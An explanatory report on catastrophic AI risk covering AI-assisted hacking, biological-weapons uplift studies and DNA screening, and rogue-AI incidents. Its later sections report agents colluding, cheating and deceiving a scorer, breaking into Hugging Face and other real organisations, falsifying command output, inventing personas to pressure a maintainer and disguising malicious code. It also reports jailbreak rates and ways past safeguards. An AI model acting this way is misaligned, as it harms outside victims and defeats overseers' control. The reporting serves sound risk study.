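The NotPetya attack began with a single break-in, which let hackers hide destructive code in an update to accounting software that businesses across Ukraine used. The American and British governments identify the hackers as Russian military intelligence. The code spread between computers by itself, irreversibly scrambled their data, and reached companies around the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It did so in about ten days, partly because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana, which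 preserved the only surviving copy of some essential data.

The attack was so expensive because it was destructive and reached thousands of organisations through shared software. Skill at breaching any one company's defences mattered less. The AI-assisted attacks disclosed so far have mostly hit victims one at a time and stolen data without destroying systems.

AI could also do as much damage as NotPetya through many smaller attacks. If each successful attack on a company did $1 million of damage (an invented figure), an attacker would need 10,000 of them to match NotPetya. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy, the computing for 10,000 attacks would cost about $1.7 million, which a large criminal gang could afford, and the attacks could run at the same time. Before AI, the same campaign would have needed thousands of skilled hackers. The price of expert labour is probably no longer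 the main obstacle, at least for anyone with a model as good as Astra and no safeguards on it.

Whether 10,000 separate attacks would count as one catastrophe depends on the definition, since California's law counts damage in a single incident. A flaw in widely used software is more likely to cause a single event of that size. Before the attack on the benefits department, British meat suppliers reported that their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe. Nobody has said publicly that AI was involved, but the case shows how one supplier's software can give hackers access to physical equipment in many places.

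### Getting hold of the model

Developers control some of the obstacles between a capable model and a disaster. OpenAI restricted who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and trained the public version to refuse requests for them. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed hacking help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

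If each attempt were independent, an 8.5% failure rate would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The real chance is probably lower, because a model that has resisted one trick will often resist similar ones. OpenAI also watches accounts for suspicious behaviour and applies stricter rules to those it considers risky, so an attacker may lose the account before the tenth attempt. An attack that takes hours also needs the model to cooperate many times. But the Mexican case shows that a patient person could overcome a model's refusals in late 2025. The NCSC expects open-weight models with hacking ability like Astra's during 2027, when refusals will offer much less protection.

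When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered the model dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to protect critical software. Some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. According to the research group Epoch AI, they argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch brought no catastrophe.

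This is good evidence against the idea that disaster follows as soon as a model with such skills goes on sale. It is weaker evidence about how much damage the skills could do, because GPT-5.5's customers used it with safeguards in place. A few months is also too short a time to learn much about rare events. Attacks as large as NotPetya were rare before AI, so even if AI doubled their frequency, most years would probably still have none.

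### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders can use the same models, often before attackers get them. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several leading models look for faults in a copy of its research platform. The models helped staff find and fix several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one in the cloud system that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

A system's owner has advantages over an intruder in finding flaws. It can read the source code, test everything openly and use the best models without having to trick them into helping. It can also start months before comparable models reach criminals. If it fixes a flaw in that time, attackers can't find it later with a cheaper model.

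But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and repairs are slow. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft published a fix for one of the flaws that the attack exploited, but many companies hadn't installed it. Hospitals and factories often run old machines that their makers no longer update, and a factory can't always stop production to install new software. Attackers can study a published fix to work out what was wrong, so finding flaws faster may even hurt organisations that are slow to install fixes.

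The NCSC now tells British organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, not days, and to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a competent security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

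The balance between attack and defence will probably differ between organisations. A large software company with its own security staff may end up safer than before, but a town's water supplier with two overworked technicians is likely to be worse off for some years. Its customers can't switch to another supplier.

### From a break-in to lasting damage

Gaining control of a network only begins the final stage of the kill chain. In Zero Energy, the models succeeded as soon as they obtained one administrator's credential, but to cause a catastrophe, an attacker would then have to do damage that the owner could not quickly undo.

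Lasting damage to ordinary computer systems is difficult to cause, because organisations can restore their files from backups. Attackers try to destroy the backups too, but they can't reach copies kept off the network. Physical equipment is harder to replace. A large electrical transformer can take a year or more to build, so an attack that wrecked several at once might cut power for far longer than one that only switched them off. Most deaths would come from the loss of services such as hospital care or clean water, and the number would depend on how long the outage lasted.

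Industrial sites also have safety valves, mechanical limits and staff who can run equipment by hand. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the one plant they attacked. AI could help to gather such knowledge, and Cooling Tower shows that a model can complete a simulated attack on industrial systems in an undefended network. The simulation has no physical equipment, so it can't show whether the model would also defeat a real site's safety equipment.

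The NCSC considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack (one that locks up systems until the victim pays) on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The forecast doesn't specify how much damage the attack would do, so it would come true even if a gang only locked a power company's billing system for a week. Ransomware gangs usually want their victims to be able to recover, since otherwise nobody would pay. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. If that is right, AI will mostly lead to more theft and extortion, and the worst attacks on infrastructure would still come from those who already want to carry them out, chiefly states at war or preparing for it.

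### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar argue that hacking by states could be catastrophic. They are concerned about fully autonomous military agents, which would plan and carry out attacks without human direction.

States already use hacking to threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water, because the prospect of mass civilian deaths puts pressure on an enemy. A small country might also want an AI agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders or cut its communications, as a cheaper substitute for nuclear weapons. Both motives would encourage governments to deploy such agents before testing them fully. If an agent then escaped its owner's control, it would already have the skills and targets to attack infrastructure. It could also keep operating by copying itself to other machines, whereas a stray drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition.

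Dubber and Lazar expect this danger well before superintelligence, because it requires little more than combining abilities that AI already has. The 2026 tests support that view. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent, though a state that had one would have good reason to hide it.

The harm the agents could do is less certain. Following the legal scholar Richard Posner, Dubber and Lazar place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the catastrophic scale. Their worked example is much smaller. An agent ordered to disrupt an election breaks into the electoral commission, learns from stolen documents when officials will print the voter lists, and deletes the lists the day before. This could throw a country into crisis, but officials who had printed the lists a month earlier could still hold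 the vote. Dubber and Lazar recommend that countries keep non-digital backups of essential services.

The comparison with drones also leaves out the hardware a capable AI model needs. NotPetya was a small program that worked on any office computer with the right weakness. A model like Astra needs expensive specialised chips, which most captured machines don't have, so an escaped agent would have to find a data centre or pay for one. It could send out simpler malware from there, but its owner's enemies, and perhaps its owner, could search for the data centre. An agent that blacked out a whole region might also cut the power to its own computers, unless it had first moved to another country or a site with its own generators.

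## Biological weapons

Unlike an escaped hacking agent, a contagious pathogen needs no computers or electricity to keep spreading. The difficulty for an attacker is making the pathogen, which requires laboratory work that a language model can't do by itself.

### Knowledge, materials and skill

A biological attack has four broad stages, and lack of knowledge is the main obstacle at only some of them.

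| Stage | Main obstacle | What a language model could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Knowledge of what is feasible and what it would involve | A lot, since the work is mostly reading, writing and judgement |
| Acquisition | Materials, equipment and suppliers' checks | Advice, but no materials |
| Laboratory work | Practical skill, equipment and time | Explanations and help when something fails, but a person has to do the work |
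| Release | A mixture of knowledge and practical skill | Help with planning, but no way to test the plan |

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. It tried several times to attack people with biological weapons but apparently killed nobody with them. Its members could read the scientific literature, so more than access to information held them back.

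An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50% chance of releasing the result effectively. The chance of doing all four is one in 400. A model that made good planning certain would only double the overall chance, to one in 200, while a model that raised the laboratory figure to 25% would multiply it by five, to one in 80. For an attacker with no laboratory experience, evidence about laboratory work therefore matters more than evidence that models can write good plans.

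### A novice with a known weapon, or experts with a worse one

In the novice scenario, AI helps someone with little training make a known weapon. The scientific problems are already solved, so the model only needs to be about as good as an expert adviser. But it has to be reliable, because a novice can't recognise its mistakes. It also has to give help that a novice can follow at a laboratory bench.

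In the expert scenario, AI helps trained scientists, probably with a government's money, make something worse than any existing weapon. They already have equipment and know how to use it. What they lack may be the solution to an unsolved problem, or one of the few specialists in the world who could help them find it. The model therefore has to work close to the limits of current science. It can afford to make more mistakes than a novice's adviser, because its users can catch many of them. (Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds roughly follow this division.)

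The expert scenario would require more capable AI than the novice scenario, but the AI might have to help with fewer parts of the work. Language models are best at reading, analysis and design. A well-equipped team might already have everything else it needs, while a novice with the same help would still face months of unfamiliar practical work.

The expert scenario could also do more damage. Health services may have tests, vaccines and treatments for a known pathogen, and some people may already be immune. There might be no such protection against a new one. COVID-19 has killed about seven million people by official counts, and at least twice as many by estimates that include uncounted deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed far more, in a much smaller world population. Neither disease was a weapon, so these figures give only a rough idea of scale. Nobody has a reliable estimate for a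 pathogen that experts designed to be worse.

Most of the potential damage comes from contagion. If each case led to two more and nothing slowed the spread, ten infections would lead to over ten million new ones in the twentieth round. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but a small release could still do enormous harm. A novice could also start a pandemic with a known pathogen if it were contagious enough.

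Even a tiny increase in the chance of a pandemic can matter as much as frequent cyberattacks. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a round figure in line with the trillions lost to COVID-19. If AI raised the chance of one by 1 in 1,000 each year, the added cost would average $10 billion a year, the same as an extra NotPetya attack every year. But in most years the pandemic would not happen, so a government could be right to worry even if it saw no damage for decades.

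### Tests that ask questions

The easiest way to measure what a model knows about biology is to give it a test. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and what to do when experiments fail, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists score about 22%, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (September 2026).

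The test is at least practical, and 172 of its questions include images, as laboratory problems often do. Some developers leave out the image questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the text questions, on which experts score 21.1%, and cautions that its results do not apply to the whole test.

A longer task is to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AI judges score models' protocols from 1 to 10, and a protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute confirmed some of the scores by having people carry out the protocols in a laboratory.

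It also found that non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the probability by less than that. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would have been 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a probability of 54%. Success would then have been 2.7 times as likely with the model, which is still a large effect.

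Results for other computer-based work are similar. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes a study of eight sets of tasks in which novices using AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three jobs that combine biology and software: writing instructions for a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments, and getting orders past the checks that DNA suppliers use. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three.

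Together, these results are strong evidence that lack of information is becoming a smaller obstacle, but much weaker evidence about whether a novice could do the physical work. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner may not know what has gone wrong or which details to mention.

### Uplift trials and where to put the cut-off

Uplift trials come closer to real misuse because people have to use the model's answers. Early trials found little uplift. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, too small to rule out chance. In a RAND exercise, teams with and without a model produced attack plans of similar viability. Both studies used models that are now very old, and neither involved laboratory work.

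Few developers had followed up by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists only one trial, by Anthropic, though it leaves out an older one by OpenAI. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and an attacker with a good plan would still have to carry it out.

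The companies also have to decide how much uplift is too much. There is no agreed answer, so Stelling and colleagues' complaint about undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift" is especially relevant here. A model that doubled a novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million would meet a test based on ratios, but would hardly change the danger. A rise from 20% to 30% would be far more alarming, even though the ratio is smaller.

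Even a precise cut-off can wrongly suggest that a model has become less dangerous. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model scored 0.77 on one of them, while its less capable predecessor scored 0.81. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earned marks, and didn't think the model had become less dangerous.

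The cut-offs for getting past DNA suppliers' checks are harder to defend. The June card requires a model to succeed for all ten test pathogens, by at least one method, to reach even the "low concern" level. Mythos 5 succeeded for two, but an attacker would need only one. Under the June definition, a model reached "high concern" if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen, but by September it had to succeed on all criteria, for all ten pathogens, by all methods. Anthropic now doubts that success in this test means a design would work biologically, and plans to drop the test. Given these problems, Anthropic is sensible not to base its overall judgement on any single score, but this also makes the judgement harder for outsiders to check.

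### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. A computer assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

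For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday on five tasks. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they model the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and made them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

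Only four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, so the difference is almost no evidence that either group was better at the task.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Forecasters in a companion study had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of finishing, and about a 75% chance if they had tripled them.

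After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both earlier predictions implied that AI would make success a little over twice as likely, which now looks too high, though the trial doesn't quite rule it out.

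Other measurements also suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% versus 55%) and did so about six days sooner. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers made many comparisons, some of them only after the trial, so these results deserve less weight than the main one. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, similarly describes the trial as having limited statistical power and finding no significant overall uplift but some signs of help with individual tasks.

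The participants' behaviour helps explain why the models didn't help more. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes with DNA, and the novices couldn't always spot them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By week eight, the people with models had become less convinced that the models were helping, and those without had become more convinced that models would have helped.

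### What the null result shows

The trial is good evidence that access to a mid-2025 chatbot did not quickly turn most novices into competent virologists. It also suggests that the danger should not be judged from question-and-answer tests alone, since the same generation of models already did very well on those.

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helped, and it does not show that novices are unable to make a weapon. Five people completed the core sequence using only the internet, and more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on skills people usually learn from a teacher. Practical skill may be less of an obstacle for some tasks than experts had assumed.

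Some conditions made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified the DNA work, and let people do each task separately rather than as one project. Nobody had to hide, raise money or deal with a suspicious supplier. Other conditions made it harder. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions or ask another person for help, and had only four hours of training in using the models. They also had only eight weeks to practise, and a determined group could take longer.

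The trial's greatest limitation is its age. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, and the other models were at least as old, except for Claude Opus 4.1, which participants had for the last few days. By late 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. People who cite the trial as reassurance about current systems are therefore assuming that a year of progress made little difference in the laboratory, and those who dismiss it because models have improved have no better evidence for assuming the opposite.

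A repeat of the trial would need more people or easier tasks, because if only 6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial of 150 people can detect only an enormous effect. The researchers suggest larger pilot studies and longer trials. Eight weeks of laboratory time for several hundred people would be expensive, but the cost would be tiny compared with the potential damage, and governments have a clear interest in the answer.

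### Whether a model can teach practical skill

Skeptics have traditionally doubted that chatbots could help a bioterrorist because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising. A protocol may not explain what healthy cells look like, or why an experiment failed when the worker seemingly followed every step. On this view, RAND's finding about attack plans understates the difficulty for novices, because they could not carry out even a much better plan.

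But models no longer just provide plans. They can also answer questions while someone is working, look at photographs and suggest what to change. The AI Security Institute found that by 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about fixing failed experiments. Models gave much worse advice than a PhD student about photographs of laboratory problems until the middle of that year, when they overtook the experts on these questions too.

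The institute also says that novices with models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the models more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship. The results may differ because the tasks or models were different. The institute's finding could also reflect effort, since people who work harder might both ask more questions and do better. The institute has not published its numbers, so for now the Boston trial is the stronger evidence on this point.

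A robot could do some of the work instead. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid, and the robot assembled DNA in three experiments. But it handled only one routine part of laboratory work, and people still had to own the robot, supply it and check the results. Laboratory automation may help experts before it helps novices, because most would-be attackers have no such robot, while a state programme could easily buy one.

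The doubts about practical skill are still reasonable, though weaker than they were in 2023. Models can give good practical advice, and it would be surprising if that never helped a beginner. We don't know how much of the gap between a beginner and a trained worker this advice closes.

### What Anthropic found in June and September 2026

Anthropic's two cards deal mainly with people who already have scientific training. In June Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It still placed the model below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

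The strongest evidence came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three from other fields, each worked with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

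Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the advantage would have been without it. Six teams is also a very small sample. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Together, the two exercises suggest that non-specialists with AI can get close to specialists at writing a plan, but nobody tested whether the plans worked.

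A more direct test in June gave weaker results. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, used Mythos 5 to develop scenarios for a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages and the least at acquisition and production, consistent with the table of stages above. Every plan had critical gaps when scrutinized.

According to the cards, both models rarely had new ideas, presented guesses as confident estimates, and began with overly optimistic plans. Mythos 5 sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and continued anyway. In September, users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This is another reason to expect experts to benefit more than novices from the same model.

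Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved an expert significant time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. One of the three chemists gave the model 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model the top score, which is for insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

The cards' conclusions about novices are based more on precaution than on measurement. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, but says it is difficult to be fully confident that it has. Most of its testers were experts, and the non-experts were science fellows at Anthropic who tried to design a new or enhanced weapon. The fellows' plans were only marginally feasible, and they needed their own scientific knowledge to get useful answers. The card reports no laboratory trial with beginners. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a weaker model, gave limited help to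 people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons, and was unsure how much it might speed up experts.

The public versions, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, block much of this biological work, and Anthropic gives vetted scientists wider access. Blocking helps less against a state. In June, Anthropic thought a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the model's files. It did not believe states were prioritizing such attempts.

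### Suspicious research in practice

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 provides rare evidence of what people ask AI for. It describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons, all involving working scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* notes that Anthropic could not say whether the scientists intended harm. Much of the same research can help people develop vaccines or recognise a dangerous natural outbreak.

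Someone asked Claude to help with a grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. A safety filter blocked the request in May. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request came through a service that hid the user's location and passed prompts Claude rejected to other companies' less restrictive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the service's operator returned under new identities.

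In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu, including work on how it adapts to mammals. The safeguards blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models. Anthropic judged that the weaker models had given limited uplift and had helped mostly with data analysis and study design.

Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning features, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. This is not a count of people trying to make weapons, because some or all of the researchers may have had legitimate purposes, and anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own machine would not be included.

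The five cases resemble the expert scenario far more than the novice one. This may be partly because a scientist's detailed questions give a company more to notice, but the cases are still a reason not to picture only a lone beginner with a chatbot. They also show that safeguards can reduce what someone gets from one company's models without ending the project. The AI Security Institute reports that safeguards have improved. In one test of biological safeguards, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past them with a known trick. In a test of a different model released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new technique. But the institute had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested.

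### Checking orders for DNA

Some obstacles to making a biological weapon don't depend on AI companies. Many laboratories order custom DNA from suppliers, who can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. This synthesis screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It makes acquisition harder, which is the stage where AI has so far seemed to help least.

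A customer rejected by one supplier can try another that doesn't screen, so the protection depends on how many suppliers do. *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), cited in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), calls for laws requiring both screening and recordkeeping. Records would help investigators trace an order after an attack, which might deter some attackers who could get past screening.

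AI could weaken this defence. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents beat the median expert at getting orders past screening. In Anthropic's tests, its models were better at meeting the criteria for evasion than at designing something that would work, which suggests a further difficulty for attackers. Screeners can also use AI, and they have an advantage if they check the customer as well as the order, because a convincing design does not give an attacker a laboratory address or a believable reason to buy.

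Screening is most effective against the novice, who has to buy nearly everything and has no scientific reputation. It is much less effective against the scientists in Anthropic's five cases, who could have ordinary reasons to order unusual material. A state programme can make its own DNA, so it may not need a commercial supplier. Screening, the cheapest protection outside AI, is therefore weakest in the scenario with the highest possible damage.

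## Rogue AI

In every biological scenario above, a person chooses to do harm, and refusals, account checks and DNA screening make that harder. In a rogue AI scenario, the system causes harm by doing something its developer doesn't want, without any person choosing that harm.

### Three levels

Takeover is the best-known form of rogue AI, but a system can act against its developer's control without coming close to one. It is useful to separate three levels:

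- In an unauthorised act, a system does something that its developers and users did not allow, and people stop it.
- In persistence, a system keeps running where no person can direct it or switch it off.
- In a takeover, AI systems lastingly remove humans' power to decide.

Each level requires certain abilities, a disposition (aims or habits that the developer did not intend) and an opportunity.

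| Level | Abilities | Disposition | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised act | Enough skill at something like hacking to affect people outside the task | Puts finishing the task above staying within its limits | Tools, a connection to the outside world and weak supervision |
| Persistence | Getting computers and money, copying its own files or hiding on its developer's machines, and avoiding detection | Carries on after its developer wants it to stop | Access to its own files or its developer's systems, and machines that can run it |
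| Takeover | Defeating organised human resistance and staying in control | Lasting aims that conflict with human control, shared by enough systems | Wide use in companies, governments and armies, or a long time undetected |

An unauthorised act and a takeover require very different dispositions. A model can commit an unauthorised act while pursuing only its assigned task, if it treats the limits on that task as obstacles. Developers reward models for finishing tasks during training, so this habit could easily arise by accident. A takeover would require aims that conflict with human control and last for months or years.

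A rogue model's opportunity to run on other machines depends partly on how its developer releases it. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights, while an open-weight model would need only a suitable machine and a way to pay for it.

The levels don't measure damage. A system that controlled a power grid might kill people with one unauthorised act before anyone could intervene, while a persistent system might do nothing worse than earn enough money to keep renting servers.

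### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account of the July 2026 break-in. It describes what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

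OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the specified way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

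Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would check their records and disqualify cheats, so they put most of their effort into fooling the scorer. As part of this, they attacked Hugging Face, because they thought data there might show how the scoring worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, and at its height, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part.

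The agents wrote in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical. The two main reasons they gave for joining were that it would help the group's research into cheating and that they were inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some settings, which may partly explain this behavior, but the investigators did not look into the training.

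In about 7% of the records, an agent falsified results by appearing to run one command while running another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. In the reasoning they read, agents discussed tampering only as a way to deceive the scorer, not people.

Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. People therefore stopped the unauthorised break-in, though not quickly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their tests, and that the agents had also entered other companies' systems.

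The group's work also persisted without any single agent having to survive. After 13 July, a new set of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted a method that earlier agents had invented for proving who had written a message.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so these findings rely on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of the same model had done about 5% of the attacking. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

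### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate would be higher among only the runs in which a model had reached the internet.

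In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

In all four incidents Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and the instructions set no limits on where the model could look for its target. The models responded differently:

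- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a stolen credential to get into a security company's database. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it concluded that it was in a simulation. It treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged.
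- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September it had changed its mind and regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its attack and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

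Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, concealed what they did or pursued goals of their own. The internal model's restraint was less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model carried on with the attack in most replays.

These cases fit the definition of rogue AI less well than the Hugging Face attack, because the models were doing a task they had been given and had not been told that the victims were off limits. The cases also leave doubt about whether people can stop such acts. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its first report had not noticed anything, and the January incident went undiscovered until August. In one run the model stopped itself, but nobody at Anthropic saw and stopped any of the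 other attacks.

### Nineteen actions in a British test

AISI had its own incident while Anthropic was searching its records. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

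Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity started on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour. People stopped this unauthorised act too, although AISI says that in several cases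 they only narrowly succeeded and relied on individuals being alert.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI had not explicitly forbidden it to use the internet against outsiders. But, as OpenAI points out, the instructions identified the networks the agents were supposed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. Some agents also misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

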